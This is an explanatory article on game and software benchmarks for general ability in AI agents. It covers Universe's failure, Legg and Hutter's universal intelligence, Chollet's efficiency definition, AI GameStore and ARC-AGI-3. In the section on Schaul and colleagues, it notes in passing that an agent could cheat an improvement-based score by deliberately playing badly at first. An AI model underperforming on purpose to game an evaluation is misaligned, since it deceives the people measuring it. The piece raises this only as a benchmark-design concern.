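# Measuring general problem-solving ability in AI agents with games and software

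## What these benchmarks are and where the idea came from

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a fixed test that researchers give to different systems to compare their results. Many benchmarks consist of questions with known answers. Others place an AI system inside a computer game or an ordinary program, such as a web browser, and score what it gets done. Some designers of these interactive benchmarks hope to measure general problem-solving ability, and not only skill at the particular games. By this they mean roughly how well a system copes with a task that nobody prepared it for. Researchers have pursued the idea since at least 2005, with quite different technology at different times. The most ambitious early attempt, OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), was replaced by a narrower successor after sixteen months.

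### The parts of an interactive test

The arcade game Pong illustrates the basic terms. Two paddles knock a ball back and forth across the screen, and a player wins a point when the opponent misses. The agent is the system that controls one of the paddles. The environment is the program that draws the screen, moves the ball, runs the other paddle and keeps the score. At each step the agent receives an observation, here the picture on the screen, and chooses an action, such as moving the paddle up or down. The environment then produces the next observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent has just done. In Pong the reward is +1 for a point won, −1 for a point lost and 0 the rest of the time. A full match, which ends when one side reaches 21 points, is one episode. The rewards of an episode add up to a final score between −21 and +21.

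Reward can be used to train an agent or to test it. In reinforcement learning, the method used to train most of the game-playing agents of the 2010s, an agent tries actions and gradually learns to repeat those that led to reward. A researcher who only wants to test an agent can use the same rewards as its score.

OpenAI trained a Pong agent for about an hour, and it reached a score of +17, while people playing the same version scored −11. OpenAI attributed the poor human scores to the game running at four times its normal speed, so the comparison measures reflexes much more than problem-solving ability.

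### What a fixed question leaves out

An exam question usually comes with a stated goal and the information needed to answer it. An agent playing Pong without instructions has to gather information by acting and infer the goal from the results. The screen does not show which paddle the agent controls, or whether it should hit the ball or dodge it. The agent can press a key and watch what moves, or let a ball go past and notice that the opponent's counter goes up. Its mistakes also affect what it faces next. An agent that gets itself into a bad position has to find its way out, whereas a wrong answer in an exam does not change the next question.

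Togelius (2016), in *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!*, argued this more broadly. The neural networks of the time excelled at recognising patterns in images and speech, but he regarded this as only one component of an intelligent system, which must also constantly decide what to do next. In *Super Mario Bros.*, for example, a player must plan a path, weigh risky routes against safe ones and predict where enemies will be, all within a time limit. His other reason was practical. He had begun his doctorate intending to work with robots, but a robot that learns from experience may need thousands of attempts, each lasting several minutes, and it breaks down. Many video games run much faster than real time, and researchers can repeat them cheaply.

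Interaction doesn't necessarily test these abilities, because an agent that plays the same game often enough can become excellent at it without having to work things out as a newcomer would. OpenAI described the standard procedure in 2016 as letting agents "twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials" until they learned to repeat the actions that were rewarded.

### Skill without generality

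Chess programs are the standard example of skill that does not carry over to other tasks. Researchers had treated chess as one of the main tests of machine intelligence for decades before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Yet a program built for chess cannot play draughts or any other game, however simple. Togelius concluded that playing chess well does not require general intelligence, since comparatively simple programs now do it better than any person. OpenAI made the same point about AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that had beaten the best human players at Go, noting that nobody could explain the rules of a different board game to it and expect it to play.

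The problem took a subtler form in the competitions that Togelius and others organised around single video games. Entries improved almost every year, but mostly because competitors found better ways to fit existing methods to the game. In the car-racing contest, the early winners used a neural network, trained by simulated evolution, to keep the car on the track. Later winners steered with hand-written rules and used learning only to map the track's shape. They drove better, but their success was less informative about intelligence in general. A rising score on one known game can therefore reflect the ingenuity of the people who prepared the agent.

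### From formal rules to unseen games

The obvious remedy is to test agents on many games, preferably ones their designers have not seen. Michael Genesereth and colleagues at Stanford University started General Game Playing on this principle in 2005. Each competing program received a game's rules in a formal language shortly before play and had to work out a strategy from them. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning machinery as what carried over from game to game. This is a real kind of generality, but a program that receives the complete rules does not have to discover how the game works.

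The Arcade Learning Environment, which Marc Bellemare and colleagues published in 2013, dropped the formal rules. It offered agents a large collection of games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. Agents saw the screen and responded with joystick movements. The environment became famous when DeepMind trained agents to superhuman skill at several of the games, but each agent had practised its own game millions of times. Togelius pointed out another weakness, which is that the set of Atari games is finite and public, so researchers can tune a whole system, knowingly or not, to the games they will report results on.

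He and his colleagues designed the General Video Game AI competition, first held in 2014, to close that gap. Entrants uploaded their programs to a server, which ran them on ten games that only the organisers had seen. After each round, the organisers added the test games to the public practice set and wrote new ones, which was practical because they had a simple language for describing arcade games. The games were all two-dimensional and in the style of the early 1980s, so the competition could test generality only within a rather narrow family of games.

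### OpenAI's Universe

On 5 December 2016, OpenAI released Universe, a much broader platform for "measuring and training an AI's general intelligence" across games, websites and other applications. The stated goal was a single agent that could use its experience in some environments to quickly master difficult, unfamiliar ones. OpenAI thought existing agents lacked this ability partly because they learned each new task from scratch. It expected that training on a wide range of tasks would let an agent build up knowledge and strategies it could reuse.

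OpenAI's central idea was to give the agent the same access to a computer that a person has. It packaged each program in a container, a sealed bundle that includes whatever the program needs to run. Remote-desktop software inside the container sent the screen to the agent as pixels and passed the agent's keyboard and mouse input to the program. A second channel carried the reward. Nobody had to obtain a program's source code or write a special connection for it, so in principle any game, spreadsheet or design package could become an environment. People could also use every environment without learning a new interface, so researchers could measure a human baseline and record demonstrations for agents to imitate.

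The first release contained over 1,000 environments. Most were Flash games, small games that ran in a web browser, which OpenAI had chosen from more than 30,000. The release also included the Atari games and 80 browser tasks called Mini World of Bits, which ranged from clicking a particular button to answering a message in a simulated email program. Publishers including EA and Valve had given permission for much larger games such as *Portal*, but OpenAI had not yet added them.

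Only 100 of the 1,000 Flash games in OpenAI's *Universe* had a reward at launch, and according to its code repository, only a few hundred environments across all types had one. Rewards were scarce because Universe was designed to work without access to a game's internals, and every Flash game stored its score differently, whereas researchers can find an Atari game's score at a known place in memory. OpenAI therefore trained a neural network to read the score off the screen, despite odd typefaces, moving backgrounds and other artwork drawn over it.

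The other difficulty was that Universe environments ran in real time, so agents could not take what OpenAI called "thinking breaks". In *Dusk Drive*, the racing game that the documentation uses as its worked example, the car keeps moving while the agent decides on its next action. Agents also had to cope with fluctuating lag. Over the public internet, an observation took about 110 milliseconds to arrive and an action another 30 to take effect.

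Expectations for Universe were still high. Clark, who worked at OpenAI, wrote in his newsletter *Import AI* that the field's strategic resource was shifting from datasets to environments, and pointed to similar platforms from Facebook, DeepMind and Microsoft. OpenAI hoped researchers would improve performance on Universe as they had on ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition. The results at launch were more modest. Agents could play Pong and some racing games, and could solve browser tasks after imitating people. None of these results showed an agent using experience from other environments to learn an unfamiliar one faster, which was the platform's purpose. OpenAI promised a benchmark for this within weeks.

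### Why OpenAI gave it up

In April 2018 OpenAI opened a contest on transfer, the use of experience from one task to do better at another, and ran it on a new platform called Gym Retro. In the announcement, *Retro Contest* (2018), OpenAI wrote of Gym Retro's predecessor, Universe, "we weren't able to get good results from that implementation". OpenAI explained that Universe environments ran asynchronously (the game did not wait for the agent) and only in real time, and that reading the state of a game off the screen was often unreliable.

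Each of these problems comes from Universe's decision to have agents use every program only through a screen and a keyboard. Training that needs millions of attempts is very slow when games run in real time, and a misread score gives the agent the wrong feedback. Gym Retro instead ran old console games in emulators, programs that imitate the original hardware, and took scores directly from the game's memory. The full version of OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018), released that May, covered more than 1,000 games, about as many environments as Universe had offered, but it had no websites or office software. It was still meant for studying generalisation between different games. OpenAI later abandoned this platform too, and the *Gym Retro* repository has been read-only since 29 May 2026.

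Two people who worked on the browser tasks have since given a different kind of explanation. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a 2025 conversation with Patel, Karpathy called the field's years of reinforcement learning on games "a bit of a misstep". He had doubted that games would lead to general intelligence, and wanted an agent that could do something like an accountant's work. But he said his own Universe project, an agent that operated web pages, had come "way too early". An agent that begins by pressing keys and clicking at random hardly ever completes a web task, so it hardly ever receives the reward it needs to learn. He thought the agent lacked the knowledge and concepts that a large language model acquires from text before anyone trains it to act. Jim Fan, who joined the project as an intern, recalled in Sequoia Capital's *Jim Fan on Nvidia’s Embodied AI Lab and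 Jensen Huang’s Prediction* that reinforcement learning more or less worked on the tasks the team had designed but did not generalise beyond them.

Both men were speaking with hindsight, after language models had succeeded. The 2018 contest offers some evidence from the time, because it removed the engineering faults and kept the learning methods. Contestants could train their algorithms on a set of levels from the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, and OpenAI then tested them on new levels it had made. In OpenAI's own trial runs, prior training on the practice levels nearly doubled one standard algorithm's score on the new ones, so some learning did transfer. But the algorithms played each new level for about 18 hours and still finished far below people who had played it for one hour. All the levels came from one series of games, which made the task much easier than Universe's, so a faster and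 more reliable Universe would probably have disappointed too.

### Language-model agents and ARC-AGI-3

Researchers returned to the idea of agents that operate a computer through its screen once language models could provide the basic ability that earlier agents lacked. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent works on a virtual computer, where it can click, type, scroll, drag and run code, as its developers explained in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*. They trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for completing hard tasks correctly and efficiently. One of them, Casey Chu, said the computer-use part was codenamed "World of Bits 2" internally, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*. He guessed that the training used roughly 100,000 times the computing power of the original project. His colleague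 Isa Fulford said that a model must already be able to do a basic version of a task before reinforcement learning can help, which fits Karpathy's account of why the first attempt stalled.

In most current benchmarks of this kind, the agent is a language model with software around it that passes observations in and actions out. Unlike the Atari agents that started from random movements, it has a great deal of general knowledge before it plays its first game. Its training data may well include writing about famous games, so designers who want to see how it handles something new have reason to build games that nobody has written about.

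ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a set of unfamiliar interactive games with no written instructions. According to Luo and colleagues, the agent must discover how each game works, infer its goal and decide how to act. In General Game Playing, which came earlier, agents received each game's rules and goal in advance.

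## Deciding what general ability is to mean

A generally able agent can handle tasks that nobody prepared it for, but a designer needs more than that description to build a test. The designer must also decide which tasks count, how much weight each gets, and whether to give agents credit for learning quickly or only for the level they finally reach. Researchers have made these choices differently, and a change of definition can change which of two agents ranks higher.

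Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives an example with two agents. One quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 at every step. The other spends its first 80 steps exploring, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 at every step. After 100 steps the quick agent has collected about 90 and the slow one 36. The slow agent catches up at step 640 and then moves ahead for good. Which agent is better depends on how much one values late rewards. An agent that is slow to learn but excellent once trained is therefore a good hard case for testing each definition of general ability.

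### Reward in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter started from an informal definition, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then replaced each part of it with mathematics. The result, which they called universal intelligence, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its score. An agent is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. An environment, μ, is a similar rule that gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. The set E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's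 complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each additional bit halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Nearly everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that expects simple patterns until it sees evidence against them will do well, on average, under these weights.

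Complexity in this sense differs from difficulty. An environment may have elaborate inner workings and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, which makes it complex but very easy.

The formula separates narrow skill from general ability. Deep Blue earns a lot of reward at chess, but chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue earns little in the others. Legg and Hutter compared it with a very basic learner that keeps a table of which action has tended to bring reward after each observation. This learner scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit some regularity in a huge number of environments.

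Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and K cannot be computed exactly. To be certain that a program is the shortest one for its job, a researcher would have to know what every shorter program does, and some of those may run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. Legg and Hutter accepted this limitation because they wanted a definition first and a test later. They compared their definition to that of randomness. Statisticians can check a sequence for many kinds of pattern but never for all of them, and if they defined "random" as passing a fixed set of checks, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed.

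Under this definition, the slow learner's overall score depends on how the environments are weighted. An environment's rewards cannot add up to more than 1, so each environment has its own schedule for giving them out. The slow learner loses where most of the reward comes early and wins where enough of it comes late.

### Whose idea of simple?

To see how much the weights can matter, suppose there are only three environments, whose shortest programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long.

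| | 1-bit environment | 2-bit environment | 3-bit environment | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | |
| Agent A's expected reward | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4875 |
| Agent B's expected reward | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4625 |

Agent A wins narrowly, although it performs very poorly in two of the three environments. The weights determine the winner here. Swapping the weights of the 1-bit and 3-bit environments would make B win by 0.6875 to 0.1875. Togelius has described universal intelligence as roughly an agent's average performance on all possible problems, a description that leaves out the weights. On a plain average of the three environments, B would also win, by 0.67 to 0.37.

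The weights can change because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In the theory, the language is that of a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. On a machine that resembles a programming language built around lists, environments made of lists have short programs and get more weight. Legg and Hutter pointed to a well-known theorem that limits this effect. Any such machine can imitate any other by using a translation program, so changing the machine lengthens the shortest programs by at most a fixed number of bits. But this limit is loose for ranking agents. The swap in the example changes no program's length by more than two bits, yet it turns a narrow win for A into a heavy defeat.

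Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a suitable choice of reference machine can bring the score of any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, arbitrarily close to the maximum. Their proof uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the player acts exactly as that agent would, and gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. A reference machine on which this environment has a very short program gives it most of the weight in the score. The choice of machine can also make a strong agent score badly. AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had described earlier, achieves the highest possible universal intelligence when it uses the same reference machine as the test, but on a suitably chosen different machine its score falls almost to the minimum.

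These machines are contrived, as Leike and Hutter acknowledged, and the proof doesn't show that a sensible choice would greatly change the rankings. But nobody has found a principled way to decide which machines are sensible. A designer could insist on machines that need only a short translation program to run on some standard machine, but would then have to justify the choice of standard machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes a more basic objection. It supports judging intelligence by decisions across a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the mathematical form.

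### Testing agents on random programs

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the definition into a test that researchers can run. They generated programs at random, treated each one as an environment, let an agent interact with it and averaged the rewards. Each extra bit of length halves a program's chance of being generated, which is the same factor of one half that appears in the formula, so the average is already weighted and nobody has to calculate K.

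They wrote the environments in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and added an instruction that produces random values. A program that never stops looks the same as a slow one, so they discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 computing steps to respond to an action. They also reversed the sign of the rewards in half of the cases, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

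Most agents faced 10,000 sampled programs each. In episodes of 100,000 steps, the agents ranked as Legg and Veness had expected. The random agent came last. Above it were an agent that only tracked the average reward of each action, then three versions of Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI that builds a model of its environment and plans ahead, came first. The order stayed much the same when they made minor changes to the reference machine. This is modest support, since all the results come from one family of machines and were checked only against the researchers' own opinion of which agents were cleverer.

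MC-AIXI is also a real example of the slow learner. It lost its top position when episodes were shorter, and attempts to modify it to do equally well in them failed. In the original definition, each environment determines how much late reward is worth. The practical version counts rewards at full value for a fixed number of steps, so whoever sets that number determines whether MC-AIXI comes first.

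A designer who adopts this approach must also accept some odd tasks. When Legg and Veness looked through the generated environments, they found the very short programs dull and many of those around 30 symbols long incomprehensible. People may not excel at such tasks. In a related experiment by other researchers, people did no better than simple Q-learning in tiny environments with random connections between states. Legg and Hutter had already allowed that a person's universal intelligence might not be very high compared with that of some learning algorithms. They saw independence from human tastes as a merit, but it is a serious drawback for someone who wants to know whether an agent could take over a person's work.

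### Learning a lot from a little

Chollet (2019) observed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a high level of skill is evidence of general ability in people, but not necessarily in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have acquired the skill through a general ability to learn, which would also help them learn other things. The developers of a chess program, however, can give it the skill without making it any better at learning.

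Developers can make a program better at a game without making it more general, either by building in knowledge or by supplying data. The later winners of the car-racing contest built in knowledge through hand-written steering rules. To illustrate the use of data, Chollet imagined a large look-up table that stores situations from a game together with good responses. Faced with a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and copies the response. With enough examples, it could master any video game for which developers can generate unlimited data, but it would never get better at handling anything unlike those examples.

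His real example was OpenAI Five, a system that beat top players of the video game *Dota 2* after training on 45,000 years' worth of play. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a given range of tasks. The definition takes into account priors (the knowledge a system has before it starts on a task), experience (the practice it gets) and generalisation difficulty (roughly, how far the situations in the test differ from those in the practice). If two systems start with similar knowledge and practise the same unfamiliar tasks for the same time, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. *On the link between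 conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses the idea as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it required.

Generalisation difficulty matters because a test that looks new may closely resemble what the agent has already practised. Even if an agent has never seen the game levels it is tested on, developers with access to the program that generates them could have trained it on any number of similar levels. Chollet called for tests of "developer-aware generalisation", in which the situations are new to both the system and its developers.

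This definition requires a designer to account for what a system already knows. To make this manageable, Chollet proposed using only tasks that depend on knowledge people seem to have from birth or soon after, such as that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, how small numbers work, and basic geometry. Tasks could not use words or learned symbols, even arrows. He added that nobody should use such a test on a system with more extensive priors. Taken strictly, that rules out a language model trained on a large share of everything people have written. Designers can still choose tasks for which most of that writing is useless, but they cannot quantify what the model already knew. ARC-AGI-3 uses a narrower kind of efficiency that is easier to measure, which is how many actions an agent takes compared with people.

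Under this definition, a slow learner gets a low mark however good it eventually becomes. This has some merit. Legg and Hutter, whose own measure gives some credit for learning quickly, noted that success in the very long run may require little intelligence, because an agent could try an enormous number of solutions until one worked. But slow learning isn't always blind search. MC-AIXI learned slowly because it was building a more elaborate model, which eventually improved its performance. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. Chollet himself offered his definition as a useful guide for research and said that other definitions might be valid in other contexts.

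The two definitions disagree most sharply about look-up tables. Legg and Hutter said they did not care how an agent worked inside, even if it used an absurdly large table of ready-made responses, so long as it succeeded in a wide range of environments. Chollet treats such a table as the standard example of skill without intelligence. The disagreement matters less in theory than it seems to, because nobody could fill a table large enough for every environment. But somebody might fill one for a benchmark of a few dozen games, and a designer who scores only final performance would have no grounds for rejecting the result.

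### General over what range?

Chollet also argued that no ability is completely general. He compared intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim, climb and learn to play basketball, which is a remarkable range for a body that evolved in the East African savanna, but could not survive on Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple mechanical rule at finding the longest route. They solve packing puzzles well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four.

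The No Free Lunch theorem supports the same conclusion. Any two problem-solving methods perform the same when averaged over every possible problem, with all problems counting equally, so one method can be better than another only over some range of problems that matter more than the rest. Chollet concluded that this range should be the tasks people deal with, because it is the only one researchers can currently assess meaningfully.

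Legg and Hutter had already argued that the theorem does not apply to universal intelligence, because its environments do not count equally. They also considered freedom from human bias a strength, since a test limited to human tasks cannot measure abilities that people lack. That last point is hard to dispute, but it does not fully answer Chollet. Universal intelligence includes every computable environment, but it still needs weights for them, and Leike and Hutter proved that a free choice of weights can produce almost any ranking. A designer who refuses to choose a range of tasks makes much the same choice, less visibly, when picking the reference machine that sets the weights.

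### All the games people would play

Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, kept the structure of universal intelligence but used games as the environments. They admitted that any restricted set of environments introduces a bias, but considered games a good compromise because, unlike random programs, they are varied, run quickly and interest many people. They also replaced Kolmogorov complexity (K) with a computable measure, which adds the logarithm of an environment's running time to the length of its description. An environment that takes very long to run therefore counts as complex even if its program is short.

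Schaul and colleagues treat slow learners more carefully than the other proposals do. Each agent gets a fixed budget of computing time for a game, which it divides between learning and evaluation. Rewards during learning do not count, so clumsy early attempts do not lower the score. The agent decides when to switch to evaluation and cannot switch back. Its score is its average reward over the episodes it completes after switching. An agent that needs ten thousand attempts to learn can use them if they fit within the budget, and one that reasons well from the start can skip the learning phase. The researchers considered scoring improvement between early and late attempts instead, but an agent could cheat by deliberately playing badly at first.

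*AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines the range of tasks as every game that people could design for one another and that at least some people could learn and enjoy. It calls this range the Multiverse of Human Games. The weight of each game reflects how likely people are to create it and pass it on, and does not depend on a reference machine. General ability then means how well an agent learns and plays a representative sample of these games, compared with a typical person who has the same time or other resources.

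Ying and colleagues defend this range by arguing that people invent games partly as practice for life, and that games together exercise nearly every human skill, from planning to reading other people's intentions. Playing games is also associated with better attention and spatial reasoning. But this evidence is about people. As with chess, a machine may be able to use a shortcut in a game that requires a person to plan. Drawing new games from a very large space makes shortcuts harder to prepare, which is probably a stronger argument for the proposal than the benefits of play.

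The weights depend on how readily a game spreads, which reflects fashion and marketing as well as the abilities the game exercises, and important but tedious tasks will hardly appear. The full space also includes games nobody has invented yet, so a designer can sample only from an accessible part of it. AI GameStore, the benchmark built on this idea, adapts popular titles from two online shops, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that it covers only casual digital games so far.

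A slow learner's score again depends on the budget. In the first AI GameStore experiment, people and models had two minutes of game time for each game. An agent that needed an hour to learn a game would have scored poorly, even if it could then outplay everyone. The definition doesn't require such a short limit, and a designer could report results for several time limits.

### One number or several

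Each of these definitions can produce a single score, which is convenient for comparing agents. Psychologists can use a single score for people and lose relatively little information, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman noticed this pattern early in the twentieth century and proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain it. Chollet remarks that a varied set of athletic tests would probably show a similar pattern for physical fitness. Machines' results on different tests need not rise and fall together, since developers can improve one skill without changing the others.

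The alternative is a profile, which reports several abilities separately. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, has worked on both approaches. In 1998 he and a colleague published the C-test, a set of letter puzzles whose difficulty is set by a formal measure of complexity. For example, the test-taker should continue the sequence a, d, g, j with m. Legg and Hutter considered the test closely related to universal intelligence but criticised it for giving the test-taker nothing to interact with. Hernández-Orallo later proposed extending the methods of psychological testing to animals and machines. As Chollet notes, by 2017 he was describing the evaluation of abilities, as opposed to tasks, as still in its infancy. He also worked on AI GameStore, which reports a profile alongside its overall score.

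To produce the profile, three annotators rated how heavily each of 100 games relies on seven abilities, including memory, planning, physical reasoning and world-model learning (working out how an unfamiliar game behaves). Ying and colleagues then compared the models' results on the games that rely heavily on each ability. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. The best scored 8.5 on a scale where the typical person scores 100. The profile shows that the models did worst on games that rely heavily on memory, planning and world-model learning, which is more useful for a developer to know than the total score.

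Still, the ratings describe the games, not the agents. A game that demands a lot of memory may well demand planning too, so a poor result on "memory games" doesn't prove that memory was the agent's weak point. The list of abilities is also a choice, since psychologists still disagree about how many there are and how to divide them. Chollet warned against treating any of their lists as a template for machines.

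A profile also leaves the problem of weights unsolved. Agents A and B from the three-environment example would have the profiles 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, 0.8, 0.9. These describe the agents more fully and fairly than either total does, but anyone choosing between them still has to decide how much each result matters. Legg and Hutter preferred a single scale for direct comparisons, though they allowed that a test might return several numbers, depending on one's view of intelligence.

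A profile describes a slow learner well if it lists learning speed and final skill separately. A buyer who will train an agent once and use it for years can then look at final skill, while one who needs an agent to handle something new every day can look at learning speed. None of the seven abilities in AI GameStore separates the two.

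## Choosing or building the environments

Whichever definition of general ability a designer adopts, somebody has to supply the games or programs. There are five main sources. Designers can take games that already exist, as Bellemare and colleagues did with the Atari suite, or use small games written in a special-purpose language, as in General Video Game AI, Ludii and PuzzleJAX. They can pay developers to invent new games, have a language model rebuild popular ones, or set tasks in ordinary desktop software. A rough comparison looks like this:

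| Source | Examples | Cost | Variety | Novelty | Resemblance to real work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing games | Atari suite | Low | Many genres, one console | Low | Low |
| Games in a description language | General Video Game AI, Ludii, PuzzleJAX | Low per game, once the engine exists | Large, within what the language can express | High only for freshly written games | Low |
| Newly commissioned games | ARC-AGI-3 | High | Deliberately wide, in one visual format | High | Low |
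| Games adapted by a language model | AI GameStore | About 30 minutes per game | Casual digital games | Familiar ideas, new levels and code | Low |
| Desktop software | OSWorld, OSWorld 2.0 | Free programs, but laborious tasks | Many kinds of office work | Low for the programs, higher for the tasks | High |

### Games that already exist

Bellemare and colleagues introduced the Atari suite in the preprint *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which offered an interface to hundreds of games designed to challenge human players. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) reports that dozens are available for testing agents. The games' makers knew nothing of modern AI, so they could not have designed the games to suit a particular method.

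An emulator called Stella runs the original game programs. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a layer of software between the agent and Stella that checks whether the agent's chosen action is valid and passes it on. This one layer serves all the games because they ran on the same console. OpenAI did not have this advantage with the Flash games in Universe, which had little in common internally.

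The Atari games include sports, puzzles, adventures and strategy, and *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* concludes that a learning algorithm able to play them all could count as generally competent. That conclusion applies to the algorithm, not to the agents it produces. Luo and colleagues give the example of DreamerV3, a learning method that used the same settings on more than 150 tasks but trained a separate agent for each, so no single agent could do them all.

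Designers who want more variety than one console offers can use modern games, but must decide how much access to the code they need. With the source code, they can pause a game or read the player's progress directly. The recent benchmark GameWorld uses only games whose source code is available. *Game2Player* (2026) allows any game that can be downloaded, so it has many more games to choose from. The strongest commercial models already get about 60% of the way through the tasks in *Game2Player*'s test set.

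### Games written in a description language

A game description language lets a designer write a whole game as a short text file, which a shared program called an engine makes playable. PuzzleScript, which the game developer Stephen Lavelle published in 2013, is a good example. Its rule for pushing crates is a single line:

`[ > Player | Crate ] -> [ > Player | > Crate ]`

The left side describes a player moving towards a crate in the next square, and the right side makes the crate move the same way. Reversing all the arrows gives a different game in which the player pulls crates.

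Hobbyists have written thousands of these games. Earle, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *PuzzleJAX*, collected more than 26,000 game files that people had saved or shared since 2013. Many were drafts of the same game, so the researchers kept only the latest version of each, which left about 8,000. The benchmark has over 2,500 distinct environments. The researchers also rewrote the engine to run faster, and checked the new engine by solving games in the original and replaying the solutions in the new one.

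In initial experiments on a small selection of games, simple search did surprisingly well compared with reinforcement learning and language models. The search program tried sequences of moves in a copy of the game and could examine up to a million positions per level. The language models received the rules and the level as text and had at most 100 moves. Neither the search program nor the language models had to discover how the game worked. A program that can try a million positions may solve a puzzle that requires insight from a person, so what a game tests depends partly on whether agents may experiment on a copy.

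The same issue arose in General Video Game AI, which had 120 single-player and 60 two-player games (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, *General Video Game AI*, 2018). Each game file lists the objects, says what happens when two of them collide and how the game ends, and gives the symbols used to draw the levels. Agents never see this file, but in the planning contests they could copy the current state of the game and try actions on the copy before choosing one, with 40 milliseconds for each decision. The learning contests removed this option, and agents did much worse. On one hidden level in 2018, a planning agent run for comparison scored 48.6, while no agent without a copy of the game scored more than 1.

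Writing new games for every event, normally with five levels each, is the main running cost of such a contest.

The language used to describe games also limits how different they can be. Ludii's developers compared several such languages in *Ludii as a Competition Platform* (Stephenson, Piette and colleagues, 2019). The logical language of the older General Game Playing competition can need hundreds or thousands of lines for a simple game, and even changing the size of the board can require many edits. Most games in that competition were variants of well-known board games and puzzles. General Video Game AI's files are much shorter because the engine already contains the behaviour of common objects, but adding a new kind of object requires programming it into the engine first. Ludii builds games from named concepts that players would recognise, and in theory it can include any rule that a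 programmer can write in Java.

Ludii also has practical limits. *Scalable Board Expansion within a General Game System* (Sacré, 2025) examined games without a fixed board, such as *Carcassonne*, in which players build the landscape tile by tile. Ludii could represent these games, but so inefficiently that agents played them less well. A collection of thousands of games can therefore be less varied than its size suggests. Every PuzzleScript game, for example, takes place on a flat grid.

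### Commissioning new games: ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation took the expensive option of setting up its own game studio. The benchmark it describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) has 135 environments, 25 public and 110 private. They share a simple format in which the agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press some of five keys, undo its last action or click on a square. Nothing changes until the agent acts, so it can take any amount of time to choose an action.

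The agent is told only that it is playing a game and should try to win. In ls20, one of the public games, the player has to find out that the aim is to move around a map, change a symbol in various ways until it matches an object, and then bring the symbol to that object.

As Chollet proposed, the games depend only on basic knowledge, such as how objects behave and simple physics like falling and bouncing. They contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and do not rely on conventions such as green meaning "go". Each game has a four-character official name, because its informal name might give away the goal.

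A game must have at least six levels, although the scoring formula in the same paper assumes five. The first level is a tutorial. Later levels are supposed to become harder by combining ideas the player has already met, and the designers rejected games that only scaled up a single mechanic. In a maze game, for instance, larger mazes would make the later levels longer without requiring the player to understand anything new.

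The studio first used Unity, a standard tool for making games, but found it too slow to work with and wrote its own engine. Each developer worked on three or four games at once, since some would be waiting for reviews or tests. Coming up with ideas was often harder than programming them.

Members of the public then tried the games at a test centre in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people attempted each game, and it could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level without help. The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 people and kept about a third of the games. If each person attended one session, the fixed fees totalled $56,000 to $68,000, or roughly $400 to $500 for each game in the final set, excluding the bonuses and the developers' pay.

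The foundation describes the benchmark as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that some people solved each game, not that a typical person would solve them all.

### Testing whether two games are really different

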